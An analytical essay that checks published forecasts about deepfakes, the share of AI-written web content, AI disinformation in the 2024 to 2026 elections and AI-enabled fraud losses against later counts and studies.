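Deeptrace's method undercounted political and financial deception by an unknown amount. The team searched for sites, channels and videos labeled as deepfakes, and someone who wants to deceive voters won't use that label. A count of online videos would also miss a cloned voice on a private phone call. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that the team largely skipped the dark web and non-English sites. Two academics told the magazine that a university, not a private company, should lead the next count.

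VentureBeat's *Synthetic media targets politics ahead of U.S. presidential election* reports that 60% of the doctored videos identified in 2020 by Creopoint, a brand-protection company, targeted politicians. Creopoint searched elsewhere and included videos made with simple editing, so its very different figure does not contradict Deeptrace's. Neither company's figure is a share of all deceptive video.

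Deeptrace later renamed itself Sensity and kept counting deepfake videos. It found 49,081 in June 2020, according to The Hindu, and New Zealand's Classification Office cites about 85,000 at the end of that year, still 90% to 95% pornographic. Discover Magazine's *Deepfakes* noted that the number was doubling roughly every six months.

Letzing, writing for the World Economic Forum, reported a much faster growth rate. Citing one startup's estimate, he wrote that the number of deepfakes was growing by about 900% a year, from 14,678 in 2019 to 145,277 by June 2020. But the 2019 count is Deeptrace's, and the June 2020 count is about three times Deeptrace's count for that month, so the 900% probably comes from comparing counts made by different methods. By Deeptrace's counts alone, the number of deepfakes grew 234% in eleven months.

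None of the numerical forecasts concerned pornography, the one harm that was already widespread. In *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, Chesney, Citron and Farid (2020) describe how strangers threatened to rape and kill the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub and published her address after a fake sex video of her spread in April 2018. She stopped writing for months. She was not a political candidate and lost no money to a scam, so a similar attack later would have counted towards neither the wager nor Forrester's total.

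### Early or wrong

Chesney and colleagues were replying to Hwang and to Keir Giles, a specialist on Russia who had called deepfakes the "dog that never barked". They argued that deepfakes had already done harm, mostly to women, and that the greatest effects on large platforms probably lay ahead. They reasoned that if a crudely edited video of Pelosi could fool so many people, a more convincing fake should do more damage. Hwang partly agreed, judging in a July 2020 paper that deepfakes tailored by technically skilled groups would become the greater threat over time.

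A dated forecast is wrong if the event has not happened by that date. The date matters because it affects when companies should spend money. Forrester, for example, used its forecast for 2020 to urge IT departments to invest more in staff training and awareness. Calling a missed forecast "early" can defend only the underlying claim that the harm was coming, and only if the forecaster says how late the harm may arrive. Without that limit, no outcome could count against the claim.

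The reason a predicted harm did not occur on time can help show whether the forecast was early or wrong. If deepfakes were too poor or too difficult to make, harm should grow as the tools improve. But better tools should make little difference if simpler methods already served criminals and propagandists almost as well.

The evidence suggests that the fraud forecast was early. In 2019, quality was a bigger obstacle than price. A custom face-swap could cost as little as $2.99 and a cloned voice $10 for 50 words, but experts told IEEE Spectrum that most face-swaps were still unconvincing, and one service needed 250 photographs of the target. A later Forrester report, described by IT Brief New Zealand, estimated that a sophisticated deepfake cost $10 to $20 and took less than ten minutes to make. By then, fraudsters had used a deepfaked video call to steal $25 million, about 100 times the loss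 in the 2019 case. In a Gartner survey covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, 62% of organisations reported a deepfake attack in the previous year, and Gartner (2025) called such attacks "mainstream". The survey counts organisations that noticed an attack, not money lost, so it cannot show when losses passed $250 million.

So far, "wrong" is the better description of the forecasts about political persuasion. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made new deepfakes with a professional actor and tested them on volunteers, who found them about as credible as false claims in text or audio. This weakens the argument from the Pelosi video, because a technically better fake may not persuade many more people than a crude one. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* found no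 significant political disruption in the first elections of 2024, although deepfakes had become far easier to make.

Barari and colleagues did find support for another of Chesney and Citron's warnings, the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss real recordings as fakes. Volunteers often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading figure from their own party in a scandal. Something similar had already happened in Gabon, where soldiers who attempted a coup in January 2019 cited the president's odd appearance in a video that many people believed was a deepfake. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation. A count of AI-enabled incidents would miss such harm, because nobody has to use AI to cause it.

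Gartner's forecast about false information cannot be defended as right but early, because no one could tell when it had come true. Forrester's could be, but a later year in which deepfake scams cost over $250 million would not be enough evidence. If those losses rose while total losses from impersonation fraud stayed on their earlier trend, criminals might have replaced emails and human voices with synthetic ones. The forecast would then have been early about the use of deepfakes, but most of the money would have been lost without them.

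## 2022 to 2026: Forecasts of how much online content would be synthetic

Forrester predicted what deepfake scams would cost. Other forecasters predicted only how much synthetic content there would be, meaning content generated or altered with AI for any purpose. Two of their forecasts became famous: that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026, and that people would share 8 million deepfakes in 2025. The 90% forecast was much too high for text on the web, the only kind of content researchers have measured at scale. Nobody has published a count that could confirm or refute the 8 million forecast.

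### Where the 90% came from

The 90% figure became well known through *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol wrote that, according to experts, "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The footnote cites only a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, and gives no page number. A reader could easily assume that the estimate came instead from the more than 80 law-enforcement experts who had taken part in Europol's workshops on future technology. Europol added no calculation and did not explain how to measure a share of "online content", which could mean a share of pages, files or hours watched.

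As Europol worded it, the forecast could hardly be wrong, because even a share of 5% is consistent with "as much as 90%". Later writers turned it into a firm prediction. Harrison's *Experts* quoted Europol's sentence correctly, but the headline said that 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) and an article from the University of Technology Sydney (2026) wrongly attribute the estimate to Europol itself, and the Sydney article in one place raises it to 92%. The $3 trillion figure for cybercrime had gained authority in much the same way. Europol's only source for the 90% estimate was a book, though readers may assume that a police agency's estimate rests on evidence the police have collected.

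In May 2024 the Norwegian fact-checking organisation Faktisk examined this altered version of the claim, which named Europol as the author and dropped the "may". CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, lists Faktisk's verdict as "not verifiable" and its headline, in translation, as "Outdated estimate of future AI-generated content". Both descriptions were reasonable, because the deadline had not yet passed, the forecast came with no method anyone could check, and Schick's book had appeared about two years before ChatGPT.

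### How much of the web AI has written

Journalists usually compare the forecast with the results of *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite. The study took a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It ran each article through three AI detectors, which use patterns in the wording to estimate whether AI wrote a text, and averaged the results.

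AI's share of new articles rose to 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and to 48% within two years. It has stayed near half since early 2025, and the latest figure, for the first quarter of 2026, is 49.9%. Graphite's earlier study of 65,000 articles gave results about 3.3 percentage points higher. Graphite used a single detector for that study, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles as AI-generated, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*.

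To find out how often the three newer detectors raise false alarms, Graphite tested them on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. To find out how often they miss AI text, the researchers had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.1% and 2% on average. These two error rates can be used to correct the result:

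true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

With average rates of 1.7% and 1.1%, this gives

(0.499 − 0.017) / (1 − 0.017 − 0.011) ≈ 0.496

so the correction hardly matters. The miss rate may be higher in practice, because Graphite tested only articles that came straight from a model, and many writers edit an AI draft or have AI rework their own. But for 90% of new articles to be mainly AI-written, the detectors would have to miss about 45% of them.

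Mixed authorship is a more serious difficulty, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) also raises. Europol's definition of synthetic media includes anything "manipulated" with AI, so it would cover an article that a journalist wrote and a chatbot polished. Graphite generally counts an article only if AI accounts for most of it. The share of articles written or edited with any help from AI could therefore be well above half.

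Graphite also counted only articles, leaving out shop pages, forum posts, social media, images, audio and video. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled many kinds of newly published English pages from the Internet Archive. They classified about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, when Graphite's share for articles was near half.

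New pages are only part of what is online. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. TechRadar's headline *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* obscured this difference, because it was about Graphite's first study, which covered only new articles.

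In the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone they estimated 33%, more than three times Pew's figure, although both teams took their pages from Common Crawl and used the same detector. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, corrected for false positives and false negatives, and left out pages with very little text. Such a large gap between two careful studies of the same archive suggests that any single percentage is a rough estimate.

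| What researchers counted | Date | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English articles | January to March 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
| New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
| All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
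| Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |

The studies also disagree about the trend. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This is hard to reconcile with the plateau Graphite found. If AI consistently wrote half of all new pages, its share of all pages would rise toward 50% at a slowing rate. AI's share of new pages is therefore probably still rising among the kinds of page that Graphite leaves out, unless site owners are replacing or rewriting old pages faster than before.

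### What people read

These percentages give a page that nobody visits the same weight as the front page of a newspaper, so they don't measure what people read. Graphite did not compare traffic to AI-written and human-written articles, though its researchers suspect that the AI-written ones get less. In a separate Graphite study, which the University of Technology Sydney article describes, AI had written only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google searches.

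*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked at whole websites instead of single pages. It found that AI had written most of the text on 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived in the first seven months of 2026, and on 13.6% of the sites that Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025. Both figures are lower bounds because the detector misses text from the newest models. Searchers may still come across mostly AI-written sites often, since at least one appeared in the top 20 results for about two-thirds of the questions.

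Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many others link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves widely linked. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group of roughly 900 sites, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group. The top group has held only about 4% of pages since 2019, but someone following links at random would have spent 30% of their time there. Real readers don't follow links at random, and much of what they see comes through social media feeds, which none of these studies covers. Still, the evidence suggests that people reading web pages see less AI text than its share of pages implies.

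How far off the 90% forecast was depends on what "online content" means. A prediction of no change would have put AI's share close to zero. For new articles, the forecast was too high by 40 points, while a prediction of zero would have been too low by 50. For all pages, the forecast was too high by 66 points, while zero would have been too low by only 24. The forecast was therefore more accurate than a prediction of no change for new articles, but clearly less accurate for all pages. No comparable measurement exists for images, audio and video, the subject of Europol's report.

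### Eight million deepfakes

In early 2025, the UK government case study *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* said that "a projected eight million" deepfakes would be shared that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. In February 2026, the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* described the same 8 million as "estimated to have been shared". A later government case study drops "estimated" and says that around 8 million "were shared". The government had not published a count to support the change from projection to fact.

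Other sources made the number sound even more certain. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributes it to "government figures". Colman's *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes* credits it to a "UK government study", though the case study contains no research on how many deepfakes people share.

The government gives no source for either number. The 500,000 matches a figure that the marketing firm Spiralytics attributes to the news agency Reuters, for voice and video deepfakes that social media users shared in 2023. If that was the starting point, it left out still images, which the government includes in its own definition of deepfakes. The 8 million is exactly 16 times as large:

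500,000 × 2⁴ = 8,000,000

Four doublings in two years means one every six months. Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, reported that rate for deepfake videos in 2020, and Europol repeated it in 2022. The government has not explained its calculation, but the match strongly suggests that someone applied the old growth rate to the 2023 figure.

Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on the doubling time, because any error in it compounds. Sensity's own counts rose by a factor of only 1.73 in the second half of 2020, and four six-month periods of growth at that rate would give 4.5 million deepfakes in 2025 instead of 8 million.

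Over a longer period, growth may have been much slower. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) puts the number of deepfake videos at 95,820 or more in 2023, compared with Deeptrace's 14,678 in 2019. That is a doubling about every 18 months. If Sensity's count had doubled every six months after December 2020, it would have passed 5 million by the end of 2023.

| Assumed growth after 2023 | Deepfakes in 2025, starting from 500,000 |
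|---|---|
| Doubling every 6 months | 8 million |
| Growth by a factor of 1.73 every 6 months | 4.5 million |
| Doubling every 18 months | 1.3 million |

The slowest of these rates may not be the most accurate, because the counts behind it are poor. In 2023, My Image My Choice, a campaign against intimate-image abuse, counted 276,149 sexual deepfake videos on leading sites alone, according to the news site DIGIT. That is almost three times the supposed total for the year. Deepfake tools also became cheaper and easier to use after 2023, so growth may have sped up.

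No published count for 2025 is enough to tell whether the forecast was right. Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, considers 8 million small compared with what the company has observed, but gives no number. The forecast is also ambiguous, because the government did not specify whether a fake video shared by a thousand people counts as one deepfake or a thousand.

### From volume to harm

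Even a correct forecast of the volume of synthetic content would be weak evidence of how much harm disinformation will do. That harm also depends on how much of the content is meant to deceive, how many people see it, and what they do as a result, and none of these necessarily increases with the total volume.

Most synthetic content is neither deceptive nor criminal, so AI's share of online content can rise without anyone being deceived. Right after giving the 90% figure, Europol wrote that people mostly produce synthetic media for games or to improve services and the quality of life. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) found in *The spread of synthetic media on X* that most of the images and videos the platform's users identified as synthetic between December 2022 and September 2023 were non-political and non-malicious. He and Govindan found that sites written mainly by AI sell goods and services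 more often than other sites do. Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text on sites that few others link to, which include those of small businesses such as roofing contractors and dog walkers.

Dolezal and colleagues used 33 monthly samples of new web pages to test whether false statements were more common in months with more AI text. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, about three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed believed they were encountering more false information as AI content spread. With only 33 months of data, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, and a random sample of web pages would contain few items from any organised disinformation campaign. Still, their result counts against the assumption that false statements increase along with AI text.

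Harm can also grow while volume stays flat. Graphite's estimate of the synthetic share had been close to half for a year when the European Digital Media Observatory's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) summarised what fact-checkers had seen in December 2025.

A small number of items can also do great damage. The 276,149 sexual deepfake videos in the 2023 count had drawn more than four billion views, according to DIGIT. Europol describes a case in which criminals used fake audio of a chief executive to make an employee transfer $35 million, though a recording meant for one employee would add almost nothing to any count of online content.

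## 2024 to 2026: Forecasts of AI disinformation in elections

More than 50 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024. Many people warned that AI would fill the campaigns with disinformation, but few gave a number or date that anyone could check. One research team predicted almost daily AI attacks by mid-2024. Researchers who looked for AI disinformation that year found much less than people had warned about and no evidence that it had changed a result. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, political groups were spending far more on AI-made advertising, but nobody had measured its effect on votes.

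### A formula for the date of daily attacks

Johnson, Sear and Illari (2024), in *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, used a "progress curve", a formula for how the gaps between attacks shrink as attackers gain experience:

τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−β)

Here τ₁ is the first gap, τₙ is the nth, and β sets how quickly the gaps shrink. The reasoning comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology, in which rivals must keep adapting to hold their position. Johnson and colleagues assume that a small, agile attacker adapts faster than a large defender. The attacker's advantage then grows with each success, so the next comes sooner. Attacks become daily when the gap between them falls to one day.

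Malicious use of AI was too new for reliable data, so the team took the curve's values from earlier attacks of other kinds. They set the first gap at about 100 days, and noted that roughly the same time passed between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar systems.

The value of β is harder to interpret. The article gives its logarithm as about 2, the same as for the first gap, which would make β about 100 and the second gap far shorter than a billionth of a second. It seems more likely that the team meant β itself is 2. The first four gaps would then be 100, 25, 11 and 6 days, the tenth would be one day, and the first ten would add up to about 155 days.

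The article does not give a start date for the 155 days. In August 2023 the same team posted a preprint, *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (2023), with the same values and a prediction of daily attacks by early 2024. The journal published the final version on 23 January 2024, with the predicted date moved to mid-2024. Adding 155 days to each publication date gives early January and late June 2024, which match the two predictions, so the team may have restarted the count when it revised the paper, although its inputs had not changed. Counting from ChatGPT's launch would have put daily attacks in May 2023, before either version appeared.

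Johnson and colleagues called their estimates "obviously crude" and their predictions "strictly speaking speculative". Their university was less cautious in GW Today's *Malicious AI Activity Likely to Escalate into Daily Occurrence in 2024* (2024), which announced the "first quantitative scientific analysis" of how bad actors would misuse AI. The article supports the study's predictions by opening with another weak forecast, that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

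### Whether the earlier attacks were a fair comparison

A forecast of this kind depends on its reference class, the past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. For its reference class, George Washington University's *Predicting and Controlling Bad Actor AI Activity* used attacks by automated algorithms on US financial markets in 2008 and Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013.

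These cases resemble AI disinformation in that agile groups used new software against slower institutions. But traders can see whether an algorithm makes money, and hackers can see whether they got into a network, so both can learn from a clear result. A propagandist who posts a fake video seldom finds out whether it changed anyone's mind, and practice doesn't supply an audience. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of influencers, political consultants and others who make such content, found that social context was a key limit on whether the content resonated or reached people.

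Johnson and colleagues also required β to be above zero, so the gaps can only shrink, and the curve can't describe a campaign in which people make two or three fakes and then lose interest. Johnson had earlier applied the same approach to terrorist attacks. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reports his warning that the pattern doesn't hold in many conflicts, including battles fought at prearranged times.

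The American elections of 2018 and 2020 offered another reference class. People had feared deepfakes before both, but little happened either time, and in 2018 the sceptics won their bet against a viral political deepfake. A forecaster who extended that record to 2024 would have expected little from AI and been closer to the truth. But two elections are a very small sample, and the tools had improved greatly since 2020. The same method would have badly underestimated how much political groups would spend on AI-made advertising in 2026.

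### The World Economic Forum's ranking

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes the Forum's warning that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies". The ranking covered false information from any source, not only AI.

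The Forum ranks risks by asking experts how severe each would be. The ranking is an average of opinions about relative importance, and no single event could prove it right or wrong. Checking it would require measuring the harm from every risk on the list in the same unit. The order could depend on the unit, since wars would almost certainly come first by number of deaths but misinformation might come first by loss of public trust. If a false story helped to start a war, the deaths could also be counted under either risk.

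A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the ratings were. If respondents gave misinformation an average of 4.8 out of 7 and extreme weather 4.7, misinformation would rank first by a margin too small to matter. It could also rank first if respondents expected every risk to be mild. The survey is better evidence of what experts were worried about than of what would happen.

### What researchers counted in 2024

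Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, had predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". After the 2024 US election, they reviewed 78 cases from WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in political content during that year's elections worldwide. They worked out what each creator had used AI for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* reproduces their main findings, which were that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

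The second finding is a rough test of uplift. If a campaign could have hired an impersonator to make the same recording, AI may have saved it money without adding to the number of fakes. But this comparison covers one fake at a time, so it doesn't measure whether AI makes it easier to produce many. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. The street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human mimic could have made one such recording cheaply, but not a thousand different ones. Like fact-checkers' counts, the database misses unrecognised fakes and probably many private ones.

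The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made several counts of elections with AI-enabled interference. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* describes the first, from May 2024, which found interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. The 112 included elections scheduled for later in 2024, so the share among completed elections must have been higher.

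The institute then studied the British, French and European Parliament elections during June and July. Its researchers confirmed at least 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). They reported "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes for the US presidential election, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

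Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published the most widely quoted figure. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections. Because the total includes false claims about unrelated subjects, such as miracle cures, the figure understates AI's share of misinformation on those topics. If they accounted for a fifth of all fact-checked misinformation, an overall figure of 0.9% would mean that AI produced 4.5% of the misinformation about them. Meta did not publish the underlying counts.

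Even if the share were several times as high, most political falsehoods would still be made with older methods. Two of the biggest false stories before the American vote were the claim that immigrants were eating people's pets and false accounts of the federal government mishandling hurricane relief. Bruce Schneier, the security researcher who reproduced Kapoor and Narayanan's findings, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either.

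Johnson and colleagues did not define an attack precisely, and whether they were right about mid-2024 depends on the definition. If one AI-written post is enough, their prediction was almost certainly correct and may have come true before they made it. *AI-driven disinformation* describes a Russian network of nearly 1,000 fake accounts on X that US authorities exposed in July 2024. Its operators used custom AI software to give the accounts realistic photographs and life stories, and a network of that size could easily post every day. If an attack has to reach a large audience, the prediction was probably wrong for the elections that the Turing Institute studied that summer. Even three times the institute's 16 cases would average less than one a day over June and July.

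Johnson and colleagues also expected bad actors to prefer basic models such as GPT-2, which runs on a laptop and has no safety filter, to the systems behind ChatGPT. At least some used ChatGPT instead. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used it to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized news outlets. OpenAI discovered the operation, but it can see only the misuse of its own products, so its discoveries can't show which tools most propagandists use.

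### From 2025 to the midterms of 2026

The 2024 counts are a poor guide to later elections because AI tools kept improving. The European Digital Media Observatory, which brings together fact-checkers from across Europe, tracks the share of their monthly work that concerns AI-generated disinformation. In its summary for December 2025, it said such disinformation was on the rise.

A monthly share is useful because much the same organisations do the checking each time, but it can rise without any increase in AI fakes. If fact-checkers examine 100 AI-made items and 900 others in one month, then 100 and 400 in the next, AI's share doubles from 10% to 20% although the number of AI-made items hasn't changed. The share can also rise because fact-checkers get better at recognising AI. It isn't comparable with Meta's figure, because the Observatory's covers fact-checkers' work across Europe and Meta's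 covers only its own platforms.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won by a wide margin. The video may have lost her some votes, but not enough to change the result.

The best recent numbers come from the Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks political advertising. It began publishing counts of AI-made ads in May 2026 with *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and updated them in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the project's October count and its figure for the 2024 election cycle. Deck (2026) gives the last figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

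| Date of count | AI-made ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | – | $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |
| November 2026 | – | $187 million |

Spending on AI-made ads rose more than 3,000-fold between the two election cycles, mainly because the starting figure was tiny. The project reported in *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) that total advertising had passed $7 billion by late October. The $187 million is at most 2.7% of that total, if both figures cover the same kinds of advertising. The true AI share is probably higher, because the project's researchers find AI-made ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and so miss subtler uses. Some of the growth during 2026 may also come from more thorough searching.

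These sums don't measure disinformation, because the project counts any ad generated or enhanced with AI, including ads that deceive nobody. Some were plainly meant to damage an opponent. Xinhua describes one that showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card reading "Death to America", and another in which a Republican candidate for governor embraced Hillary Clinton. Viewers may differ on whether such an ad is a caricature or shows a real event. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

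A count of false claims doesn't show what part AI played in them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found 32 false claims about the midterms in 432 places across 12 platforms by 26 October. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that NewsGuard did not say all of the claims were AI-generated.

The increase in AI advertising somewhat supports the view that the 2024 warnings were early. But Johnson and colleagues had in mind extremist communities producing text on their own laptops, whereas much of the AI content researchers could count in 2026 came from political groups that paid openly for advertising. Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads.

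### Making, seeing and believing

Forecasts of election disinformation often do not distinguish between how much AI content people make, how many voters see it, and how it affects what they believe or how they vote.

| Outcome | Evidence from 2024 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much people made | 78 known cases reviewed worldwide | $187 million of spending on AI-made US ads; rising share of European fact-checks |
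| How many saw it | At least 16 viral cases in European elections, more in the US | Heavy spending suggests large audiences, but no count of viewers |
| Whether it changed beliefs or votes | No evidence of a changed result | Not yet measured |

A large amount of content may reach almost nobody. Clegg reported that most of the covert influence networks Meta removed had struggled to build real audiences. In October and November 2024, Meta blocked most attempts by Doppelganger, a large Russian operation, to target Americans before any user saw the content. Advertisers pay for an audience, however, so the growth in AI-made ads probably did increase the number of people who saw AI content.

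The effect on votes is the hardest of these to measure. If 3 million people saw a fake video and it changed the votes of one in 200, that would be 15,000 votes, or 0.3% of the total in an election with 5 million voters. A change that small could decide a close race, but no ordinary opinion poll could detect it. So when researchers find no evidence that AI changed a result, they can rule out a large effect more confidently than a small one.

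There are still good reasons to expect small effects. In evidence to Parliament, the Turing Institute said that misleading AI content was scarce in 2024 compared with false statements by politicians and influencers. People who saw deepfakes also often agreed with the message already, so the fakes reinforced political divisions more than they swayed undecided voters. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, deepfakes were about as credible as false claims in other forms, which suggests that AI may add little even when a fake does persuade someone.

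Election results would not reveal every kind of harm. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. By September 2026, experts worried that voters would start to doubt real footage too (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

Defenders of the 2024 warnings can argue that the harm stayed small because companies and governments heeded them, and some evidence fits this explanation. In February 2024, Meta and dozens of other companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to help keep deceptive AI content out of that year's elections. In the month before the US election, Meta rejected 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of five leading politicians. The consultant behind the fake Biden calls faced a $6 million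 fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact noted that nobody repeated the stunt. *Generative Propaganda* found that people often made their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks, as we would expect if deterrence were working.

The 590,000 requests are weaker evidence than they appear, because Meta did not say how many came from people who wanted to deceive anyone. Many users may have wanted a joke, and one person may have tried dozens of times. If 1% of the requests would have led to a deceptive image, Meta prevented 5,900 such images, or fewer if some of those users switched to another generator.

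The claim that filters prevented the harm also fits badly with the reasoning of Johnson and colleagues. They expected bad actors to use small, freely available models because nobody could filter them. Filters on commercial systems could not have stopped such attacks, so anyone who credits those filters has to accept that the team was wrong about how the harm would arise. And if deceptive content was cheap to make without AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan found, people stopped by a filter could have made it another way.

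The 2026 midterms are a partial test of the prevention argument, because if it is right, harm should increase when safeguards fail to keep up. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, tested popular AI systems that year and found only one major improvement in the safeguards of image generators. Ahmed, who worked on the tests, writes that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. AI-made advertising increased enormously over the same period, which fits the argument. But the tools had also become better and cheaper, and campaigns had grown more willing to use them, so we can't attribute the increase to weak safeguards alone.

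Comparing similar states with different laws would give better evidence of whether the laws work. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) describes how laws on disclosing AI in political ads differ from state to state. If deceptive ads fell in states that passed strict laws but kept rising in similar states without them, the laws probably had an effect. Researchers would need to count ads the same way in both groups of states, before and after the laws took effect, and check that campaigns had not just moved the ads online.

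Platforms could also use their own records to show whether users whose requests they rejected gave up or posted similar fakes from elsewhere, but outsiders can't currently check this. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reports that Turing Institute researchers called for rules requiring platforms to give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

Forecasters can also make the argument testable by publishing two numbers in advance, one for the harm if nobody acts and one for the harm if companies and governments adopt stated safeguards. Without these conditions, a defender can say the forecast was correct if the harm happens, or that it helped prevent the harm if it does not. Johnson and colleagues calculated how opponents of bad actors might contain them, and concluded that containment would work if the opponents were the stronger side. But their mid-2024 date did not depend on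 whether anyone attempted containment.

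## 2023 to 2027: Forecasts of AI-enabled fraud losses

Fraud losses are easier to measure than political persuasion because victims report them in dollars and the FBI totals them every year. In May 2024, Deloitte used those totals to forecast that generative AI could enable US fraud losses of $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. This became the best-known forecast of AI-enabled fraud. Total losses in 2025 were within 3% of the level Deloitte's growth rate implied. But losses had grown faster in the three years before 2023 than in the two years after, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 4.3% of 2025 losses.

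### How Deloitte reached $40 billion

Deloitte opened its forecast with a January 2024 video call in Hong Kong that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The call featured deepfakes of Arup employees, including its chief financial officer. Deloitte expected such incidents to multiply as the tools became cheaper, and used the FBI's complaint data to estimate the losses.

Its staff gave each of the 26 types of crime that IC3 tracked a "generative AI fraud risk" score. They then chose a growth rate to 2027 for each type under three scenarios, in which criminals adopt generative AI at a conservative, base or aggressive pace. Deloitte says that it relied on historical trends and on the judgement of its own fraud specialists. The calculation was presumably a sum over the 26 types:

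losses in 2027 = Σ Lᵢ × (1 + gᵢ)⁴

where Lᵢ is what victims lost to crime type i in 2023 and gᵢ is the growth rate the staff chose for it.

Deloitte's note on its method does not give the scores, the growth rates or any probabilities for the scenarios. The most direct test of Deloitte's reasoning would have been whether the crimes it thought most exposed to AI grew faster than the others, but readers cannot check this without the scores.

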